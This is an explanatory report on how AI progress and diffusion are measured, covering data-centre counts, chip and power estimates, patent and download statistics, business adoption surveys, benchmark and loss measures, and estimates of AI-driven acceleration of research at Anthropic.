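Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, about 12 times as many as in China (449). It also counts more in Germany (529) and the United Kingdom (523) than in China. These figures include data centres of every kind, many of which have little to do with AI, and Stanford HAI warns that they do not reflect size, computing capacity or utilisation.

Counts of data centres also depend on how they are defined. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, reports that China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, more than the AI Index's total for Chinese data centres of all sizes two years later. Epoch AI treats neighbouring buildings with the same operator as one data centre, usually if they are less than 10 km apart, whereas another database might list each building separately.

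The larger problem is that data centres differ so much in size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2, yet each counts as one data centre. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A country could add hundreds of small data centres without adding as much AI capacity as one of these sites.

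Chip imports are better evidence of national capacity than the number of data centres. Epoch AI uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to calculate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American lead is therefore about 7 to 1, which is smaller than the count of data centres suggests. That count also places China behind two countries with far less AI computing power.

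Electrical power is another common measure of size, but it can be misleading when the chips differ. Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, which is 18% of the 946 megawatts Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in September 2026. But it has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less than half as much computation per watt as those in Colossus 2.

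World totals for power also depend on assumptions. The AI Index gives 29.6 gigawatts for the end of 2025, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. Epoch AI calculates such totals by multiplying the rated power of all the chips sold by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. A multiplier of 2, which Epoch mentions elsewhere as typical, would give about 24 gigawatts. Both figures assume that every chip runs at full power at the same time, so actual consumption is lower. The last quarter in the AI Index's power chart is also incomplete, with growth dropping from 5.3 gigawatts in the third quarter to 2.3 in the fourth.

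### How much warning hardware gives

Outsiders can follow the construction of a large data centre from the start. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023. Satellite images showed the first AI building structurally complete in February 2025, and by June moving fans on its cooling towers indicated that it was running. The land clearing was therefore visible 20 months before the site had any working AI chips. Any model trained there would come later still, followed by papers about it.

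Early images may not show what a site is for. Workers cleared three zones at Horinger at the same time, but only two later got the heavy cooling equipment that AI chips need. Once that equipment is visible, Epoch can also project future capacity. It expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. For the second figure, Epoch assumes that one unfinished building will take about as long to build as similar ones did, and that Huawei will fill about 76% of the building's space with a chip that has only recently gone into production.

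Supplies of components can give even earlier warning. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI expects shortages of it to limit Huawei's output for several years. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will produce for it in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Officials can use such limits to judge whether a company can achieve its announced plans.

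Growth in world computing capacity may still be a poor guide to what the leading laboratories can do, because they use less than half of it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total grew in 2025. The capacity of the largest single data centre has also grown faster than chip sales, doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count. These figures are more useful than the world total for anticipating the next large training run.

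Measures of hardware don't capture improvements in software. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain little of the fall, even at the low end. There, the remaining factor of about 7 must come from other sources, such as more efficient models and lower profit margins. If all of it came from efficiency, a world with 2.6 times as much computing capacity could do about 18 times as much of the same work.

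Training can improve just as abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured a sevenfold speed-up in OpenAI's models that began in February 2026, when growth in world chip sales was steady or slowing. OpenAI's own computing power may have grown faster than the world's, but an official who watched only chip sales would not have anticipated the speed-up.

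## Measuring how far and how fast AI spreads

As models become cheaper to run, more people can use them, but counts of chips and data centres don't show who uses them. Analysts measure four kinds of spread: across technical fields, across countries and organisations, from the leading models to freely available ones, and into everyday use. AI can spread in one of these ways without spreading in the others.

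### Spread across technical fields

When an inventor in medicine or transport cites an AI patent, that is evidence that AI has reached the field. The generality index measures how evenly such citations divide among fields:

G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where s₁ is the first field's share of the citations, s₂ the second's, and so on. Suppose that AI patents get 40% of their citations from medicine, 30% from transport, 20% from farming and 10% from textiles. The squares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the index is 0.70. It would be 0 if every citation came from one field and 0.75 if the four fields had equal shares. The index is also the probability that two citations picked at random come from different fields.

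*Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) calculated the index for US patents granted from 1990 to 2019, leaving out citations from a patent's own field. With the broadest sections of the patent classification, the index was 0.76 for AI patents found by keywords and 0.68 for the US patent office's much larger set. Citations split equally among about four sections would give the first score, and among about three, the second. With hundreds of narrower classes, the scores rose to 0.96 and 0.93, so scores are comparable only if they are calculated with equally fine classes.

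A group of patents can score highly even if each invention has few uses, as long as the inventions come from many fields. US patents as a whole scored higher than AI patents. But when Hötte and colleagues counted how many fields cited the average patent, the number was higher for AI patents. This count is better evidence that AI is useful in many fields.

Scores for individual recent patents are also too low. A patent with a single citation always scores 0, and one with n citations scores on average (n − 1)/n of its true value. With five citations, a patent with a true score of 0.70 would score 0.56 on average. Multiplying the score by n/(n − 1) removes this bias.

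In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI. They applied it to 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Between 1980 and 2025, the share of papers that used AI grew almost 11-fold in geology, doubling about every 13 years, and 52-fold in biology, doubling about every 8 years. They also found that growth accelerated as deep learning and then generative AI arrived.

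The number of AI papers is less certain than the trend. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. If it wrongly flagged one in 200 non-AI papers, about two-thirds of the papers it identified would be mistakes.

Researchers in all six sciences use AI, but their use is concentrated in certain topics. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics than other papers, apparently because researchers use AI mostly where data are plentiful. An index that only compares whole disciplines would not show this concentration.

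Titles and abstracts also rarely mention that a researcher used a chatbot. Epoch AI looked for acknowledgments instead and found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged a language model. Some of the rise in mathematics may come from researchers becoming more willing to disclose AI use.

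### How quickly inventors take up new ideas

One way to measure how fast AI spreads is to average the time between a patent and the later patents that cite it. In Hötte and colleagues' data, this average was about 13.7 years for AI patents granted in the 1990s, 9 to 10 years for the 2000s and 4.3 years for the 2010s. Inventors seem to have become three times as fast at taking up AI ideas.

Most of this fall occurs because the data end in 2019, so newer patents had less time to collect citations. A patent from the mid-1990s had about 25 years, one from the mid-2000s had 15, and one from the mid-2010s had 5. If every patent had collected citations at a constant rate, the average delays would have been half as long, or 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5 years. These delays fall more steeply than the observed ones, even though the calculation assumes no change in how inventors behave. The observed averages are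 therefore not evidence that ideas are spreading faster.

A survival curve avoids the problem by including each patent only for the years in which researchers could observe it. The curve shows the share of patents that are still uncited at each age. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patents get their first citation within a year, which leaves 80% uncited. Of the other 800, 300 are only a year old, so they drop out. If 100 of the remaining 500 get their first citation in the second year, 80% of that group is still uncited, and the curve falls to 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. Dividing the 700 uncited patents by 1,000 would give 70%, which is too high because 300 of them have not yet had a second year.

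Stanford HAI published curves showing how long AI patents from different countries took to receive their first citation. Most were cited within two or three years. After ten years, 19% of US patents were still uncited, compared with 32% of Japanese, 42% of South Korean and 44% of Chinese ones. Some of the US lead is probably because US patents have long reference lists and mostly cite domestic inventions. The ten-year figures also cover only patents published by about 2014, before most of the growth in Chinese patenting.

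These curves compare countries, so they don't show whether diffusion is speeding up. To measure that, an analyst would need a separate curve for each publication year and would have to compare the curves at the same age. They could compare, for example, the share of 2012 patents cited within three years with the share for 2018. A rise in that share could still be misleading, because the yearly number of AI patents grew 34-fold between 2010 and 2024. With so many more patents to cite it, an invention is likely to get its first citation sooner even if inventors are no quicker to learn from each other.

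### Spread across countries and organisations

Software records are more current than patents. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, had about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, up from 1,549 in 2011, according to Stanford HAI, which describes growth as "accelerating 23.7% from 2024". That figure is probably the increase in the number of projects, in which case growth has slowed sharply from its average of about 80% a year since 2011.

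Most of these projects are personal experiments that attract little attention. Only 206,880 had at least ten stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The United States had 31.7% of these more popular projects in 2025, down from nearly 80% in 2011, while Europe had 24.5%, China 11% and India 5.2%. AI programming has spread to more countries, but the figures understate China's share because many Chinese programmers use domestic websites instead of GitHub. Attention has spread less than production, since US projects have received about 43% of all stars.

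Downloads are the best evidence of how models spread. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many of their results, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, one popular program downloads a small Meta model every time its developers test their code.

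Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Their share then fell steeply as hobbyists and online communities began to adapt image generators and other models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and US developers 15.8%. But 57.6% went to models from unaffiliated users or international online groups, which the data do not assign to a country. Excluding those models, China's share was about 40% and the US share about 37%.

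The ranking also depends on who gets credit for an adapted model. The account with the most downloads, at 16.4%, belonged to the LM Studio community, which repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. Crediting the original developers would move those downloads to them. Longpre and colleagues use both methods, so an analyst comparing two charts should check that both charts assign credit the same way.

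Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which equals one minus the generality index. Concentration fell after 2022 as more developers entered, but they think the success of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models may be concentrating the market again. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a company may download a model once and offer it to thousands of employees, and other downloaded models may never be run.

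### How far open models trail the best closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

Epoch AI estimated the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by taking the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index and finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points. Since the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, that gap represents nearly seven months of progress, so the stricter estimate seems more realistic.

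Open-weight models may trail closed ones by even more than six months. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers train more specifically for the public ones. It also cannot score closed models that companies have not released. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower the scores and exaggerate the gap.

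The lag matters most for dangerous abilities, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking and cyber defence skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

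AISI warned that this narrowing did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures do not show that the lag has grown again. Most of the recent estimates fall between four and seven months, with no clear trend.

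The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. A four-month lag amounts to 2 points when the best models improve by 6 points a year, and to almost 5 points when they improve by 14.

The lag depends partly on which models companies choose to release with open weights. Alibaba, for example, has released many open-weight models but offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. If the leading open-weight developers all did the same with their best models, the lag would grow by a day each day, even if those developers were catching up with their rivals.

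AI capabilities can also spread without anyone releasing a model's weights, because later developers can train an equally good model for less money. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that this has two effects. More developers can afford to reach a given level of capability (the access effect), but each developer can also get better results from its existing budget (the performance effect). The richest developers can therefore keep reaching new capabilities first.

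Suppose one company can spend $1 billion on training and another $10 million, and the effective compute a dollar buys triples each year. The smaller company can match the larger one's present model in just over four years, because 3^4.2 ≈ 100. By then, the larger company can train a model with 100 times as much effective compute as its present one, so the ratio between the two companies has not changed. Whether the difference between their models' abilities shrinks depends on how much each further increase in compute improves a model.

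Free downloads shorten the wait from years to months. Models also become easier to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Running costs vary widely even among open models. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far.

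### How many businesses use AI

Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that 88% of organisations use AI. The US Census Bureau's survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026 found that only 24.6% of US firms did, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

The 88% comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, and the survey's 2026 edition had a similar result. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that the newer survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and that 36% of the respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. They reported whether their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business, so a multinational counted as using AI even if only one team did so regularly. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's contribution to the world economy.

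The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of US employers, most of them small, and asks whether each business used AI in the past two weeks. It sends the survey to 200,000 firms at a time, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The headline figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size.

Weighting firms by employment makes a large difference to the measured rate of AI adoption. Imagine 99 firms with five employees each, of which 20 use AI, and one firm with 1,000 employees that also uses it. 21% of the firms use AI, but 74% of the employees work for a firm that does. In the Census data for November 2025 to January 2026, weighting by employment raised the adoption rate from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

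Firm size explains only part of the gap between 24.6% and 88%. Even among US firms with at least 250 employees, AI use averaged 40.7% in recent Census surveys. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in who answers the surveys. Managers who agree to answer a questionnaire about AI may be unusually interested in it, and the person who completes a government form may not know what every department uses.

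For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. Surveys of individuals can give higher figures than surveys of firms. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, when about 18% of firms reported using AI.

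| Share using AI | Who is counted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | Organisations worldwide, as reported by McKinsey's respondents | 2025 |
| 69% | Firms in four countries, as reported by senior executives | Published early 2026 |
| 55.9% | US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for an AI product | September 2026 |
| 41% | US individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 |
| 32% | US firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 |
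| 24.6% | US firms, each counted once | 21 September to 4 October 2026 |

Ramp runs a business spending platform, and its figure covers only companies in its own data. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, states that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, which matches Ramp's figure but extends it to businesses Ramp does not cover. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) similarly reports that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, but the underlying survey counted adults who said that someone in their household had used them.

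The Census series is the best of these for judging the pace of adoption in the United States, but it has breaks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, reports that the share of firms using AI this way rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The Bureau then asked about AI use in "any of its business functions", which also covers uses such as drafting emails, and the first result was 17.3%. Joining the two series would show a sudden surge in adoption caused mostly by the new question.

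The Bureau also changed its wording on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the former name was artificial intelligence. The 24.6% figure is the last collected with the old name. The Bureau also draws a new sample every year, and its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* lists 26 July 2026 as the end of collection for the previous sample. Some of the rise from 19.8% in early May to 24.6% in early October may therefore reflect a different set of firms.

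### Fitting a curve to adoption

Analysts often forecast adoption with a logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here y is the share of firms using AI at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and m is the date at which the share reaches half the ceiling. Rearranging the equation gives a straight line:

ln(y / (L − y)) = k(t − m)

To fit the curve, an analyst chooses a ceiling, calculates the left-hand side for each survey and draws a line through the results. With a ceiling of 100%, the Census figure of 17.3% in November 2025 gives −1.56, and 24.6% in October 2026 gives −1.12. The two surveys were 0.88 years apart, so k is 0.44 / 0.88 = 0.50 a year. Other ceilings fit those two surveys equally well:

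| Assumed ceiling | k | Estimate for May 2026 | Forecast for October 2027 | Forecast for October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 21.6% | 28% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 21.0% | 33% | 40% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 20.9% | 35% | 47% |

The actual figure for May was 19.8%, below all three estimates. Because those estimates differ by less than one percentage point, the May figure is almost no help in choosing between the forecasts, which differ by 17 points in October 2028.

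Software can estimate the ceiling instead of assuming it, but small errors in early surveys then have huge effects. For three evenly spaced surveys, let a, b and c be 1 divided by each result, in order. The curve that passes through all three has a ceiling given by

1 / L = (ac − b²) / (a + c − 2b)

Suppose that AI use will level off at 80% of firms, and that three yearly surveys find 10%, 17.8% and 29.1%. The formula gives a ceiling of 79%. If the middle survey is one percentage point too high, the ceiling drops to 46%. If it is one point too low, 1 / L is negative, so no logistic curve with a ceiling fits the data.

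Later surveys are much more informative. If three surveys taken two years apart give 29.1%, 55.7% and 72.1%, the same one-point errors lead to ceilings of 78% and 82%. By then, however, most of the firms that will ever use AI already do, so the forecast is of little use to an official who wanted time to prepare.

The ceiling on adoption may also change. Better or cheaper models can make AI useful to firms that had no reason to use it before, and a broader survey question can raise the share of firms counted as using it.

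Firms' plans may predict AI use six months ahead better than a fitted curve does. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of firms surveyed by the Census Bureau at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June was in line with those plans. Firms' answers to the survey for November 2025 to January 2026 implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. By early May the share was 19.8%, with part of the six months remaining.

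## Comparing the indicators with each other and with what AI can do

The share of US firms using AI rose by about two-fifths in less than a year, while the number of AI papers grew 6.3% in a year. Growth in such different series can be compared using doubling times.

| Indicator | Latest growth | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 6.3% | 2024 | 11 years |
| AI patent grants | 8.2% | 2024 | 9 years |
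| Notable models, as published | −3% | 2025 | Falling |
| Notable models, comparing first counts | 56% | 2025 | 19 months |
| Generative AI patent families | 100% | 2025 | 12 months |
| Corporate investment in AI | 130% | 2025 | 10 months |
| Computing power of chips sold | × 3.3 a year | Since 2022 | 7 months |
| Computing power of chips sold | × 2.5 a year | Since 2024 | 9 months |

The patent families come from WIPO and the computing figures from Epoch AI. Stanford HAI's AI Index published the rest.

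The rows cover different years, which exaggerates the gap. In 2024, the latest year for papers and patents, corporate investment grew by only 26%, a rate that would double it in three years. From its 2021 peak to 2025, its doubling time is almost six years. Among the fast-growing series, only computing power has sustained rapid growth for several years.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports, from older data, that the training compute of frontier models doubled every 5–6 months between 2010 and 2024, and that private investment doubled every 27 months. For comparison, the number of transistors on a chip has historically doubled about every two years (Moore's law). Private investment has since grown faster, with a doubling time of about ten months in 2025. Growth in training compute may have slowed. The largest known training runs of February 2025 and October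 2026, Grok-3 and GPT-6 Astra, imply a doubling time of about 18 months, although two models are too few to establish a trend. The paper's figures are averages from single exponential curves, so they don't show when growth rates changed.

### Task length and benchmark scores

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a set probability. Length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *The economic alignment problem* uses METR's data for 2019–2025 and finds that the time horizon for an 80% chance of success doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. That would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

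A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable. *The economic alignment problem* equates task length with capability, and projects that models in 2030 will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. This implies that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. The same paper cites a framework that scores AI across ten areas of human thinking, by which GPT-5 is only about twice as capable as GPT-4 (57% versus 27%).

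The time horizon is also becoming less informative for the most capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. As models come to complete nearly all of METR's tasks, the measured growth rate could fall while the real one rises.

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any one set of tasks, but its individual scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, the leader in June 2026, a score of 162 with a 90% interval of 159 to 166. That interval spans almost half a year's progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. No later model had scored higher by early August, but two months without a new record is weak evidence of a slowdown when the scores are this uncertain.

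Benchmark scores also depend on what companies train their models to do. This may be why Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Models get five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working within these limits. Progress may have sped up mainly on the kinds of task companies train for, in which case the index overstates the acceleration of AI in general.

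### How well models predict text

The sevenfold speed-up that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's models was in pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. This is the error that remains after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text.

OpenAI published the figures on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI companies should adopt this measure as a standard, because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the speed-up and 14% a year after it.

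Loss can change little over years in which models become more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4. An official who relied on loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI's models barely improved between 2023 and late 2025.

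This is because most of the improvement in those years came from the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

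Since February 2026 the two measures have disagreed in the opposite way, with loss improving much faster while Epoch's index has stayed close to its earlier trend. On 5 December METR proposed that differences in how much models gain from producing more output could explain why loss shows a break when Epoch's index and a similar one from METR do not (reported in Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

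The loss figures may also be misleading. OpenAI measured them on a small sample of its own code. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, the units a model predicts, when it released GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change could have hidden some progress in 2024. OpenAI could settle much of this by measuring the same models on several larger sets of text and dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

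### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies' own figures suggest that AI now does a large part of their research work. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but colleagues at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that lines of code are as good and as concise as before. If AI used twice as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold increase in code would represent only a fourfold increase in work.

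According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the pace cannot continue for long. The figure also doesn't measure what the researchers discover using the agents.

The best evidence on actual progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

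The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Staff can work much faster without AI improving much faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to work for progress to double:

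1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they have to work at the square of that rate, or four to nine times as fast.
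3. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more. Cotra's rough final figure is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's figure. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because self-reports are unreliable and Cotra's estimate rests on simple assumptions. If both estimates are roughly right, a company could truthfully report that AI had made its researchers ten times as productive when its models were improving only twice as fast.

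METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) notes that growth in training compute did not speed up, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have got the same boost from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got earlier, in 2024. Future scores could help distinguish these two explanations. Anthropic's growth rate should stay at its new level if reasoning training caused the acceleration. If AI is driving it, the rate should rise further as the AI improves, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back.

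Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is double the earlier pace. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low. METR's estimates of 1.4 and 1.9 are both below two, but the interval around the higher estimate extends well above that.

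### Why some counts grow slowly

Late data explain most of the apparent fall in notable models, but not the slow growth of papers and patents. The first counts of papers and patents also rose by only 6–7% from one year to the next. An analyst can check any series for late data by seeing whether later editions raise the totals for past years.

For patents, the reason could be the time offices take to examine applications, in which case grants should rise sharply in 2026 and 2027. If they do not, applicants may have lost interest in patents, or examiners may be refusing more applications.

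Companies write too few papers for secrecy to explain the slow growth in the number of AI papers. For that number to have grown 2.5-fold in 2024, as computing power did, companies would have had to hold back about 349,000 papers, more than the total published that year. Secrecy matters most at the frontier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss figures also help competitors. Measuring how much research is missing would require confidential records of the experiments and findings that companies chose not to publish.

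Saturation is a more likely explanation for papers. The number of trained researchers who can write them cannot double every nine months, however many chips there are. AI already makes up about two-fifths of computer science papers, so there is also less room for researchers elsewhere in the discipline to move into AI. If the field is saturated, papers per researcher should be roughly constant, and AI papers should be growing faster outside computer science, where there is more room. Running the same classifier on every discipline would test the second prediction.

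Another possibility is that each new model now brings more progress, so that AI can advance quickly with fewer releases. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough test:

| Period | Notable models | Models that set a new top score | Rise in top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 98 | 6 | 16.5 points |
| 2025 | 95 | 7 | 12.4 points |
| January to early August 2026 | – | 4 | 7.4 points |

The average record-setting model raised the top score by 2.7 points in 2024, 1.8 in 2025 and 1.9 in 2026. The 2024 average is high because the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, added more than six points each. Progress per record-setting model has not been rising since then. More importantly, only seven models set records in 2025, while Epoch listed 95 as notable. The top score could have risen just as far if developers had released half as many of the other models.

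OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records, Anthropic 3 and Google DeepMind 2. This supports the view that fast progress depends on a few firms with very large budgets, while the counts mostly measure the work of other organizations. According to Epoch AI, spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, faster than the total computing power of all chips sold.

Concentration is not the whole explanation, because other developers are catching up. The few leading firms set the records, but the rest follow within months. The best model from any other company was 9.6 points below the top score at the end of 2024, 8.2 points below at the end of 2025, and 5.2 points below in early August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closest.

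### Combining indicators into one score

A composite index combines many indicators into one score. In Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, Fattorini and colleagues compare 36 countries using 42 indicators in eight groups: research, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy, public opinion and infrastructure. A panel of experts helped set the default weights. Responsible AI has a lower weight because little data on it is available. With these weights, the United States ranked first for 2023 by a wide margin, followed by China and the United Kingdom.

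Before they can be averaged, dollars, papers and patents need a common scale. The OECD's handbook on composite indicators describes one common method, min-max scaling:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The table applies it to four indicators for the United States and China. This is a simplified example, not the tool's own calculation, and it assumes that the lowest country's value is near zero on each indicator.

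| Indicator | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | 100 | 4 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 100 | 60 |
| Patent grants, 2024 | 16 | 100 |
| Publications, 2024 | 41 | 100 |
| Average with equal weights | 64 | 66 |

With equal weights for the four indicators, China leads by two points. If investment and models get 26% each and the other two 24% each, the United States leads by 66 to 65. There is no good reason to prefer one set of weights to the other, so these data do not support either ranking.

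The choice of scale can matter even more than the weights. If the lowest country has $100 million of private investment and the analyst takes logarithms before scaling, China's investment score rises from 4 to 61, and its average from 66 to 80. Adjusting for population changes the order again, moving smaller countries such as Singapore up the ranking in the Vibrancy Tool.

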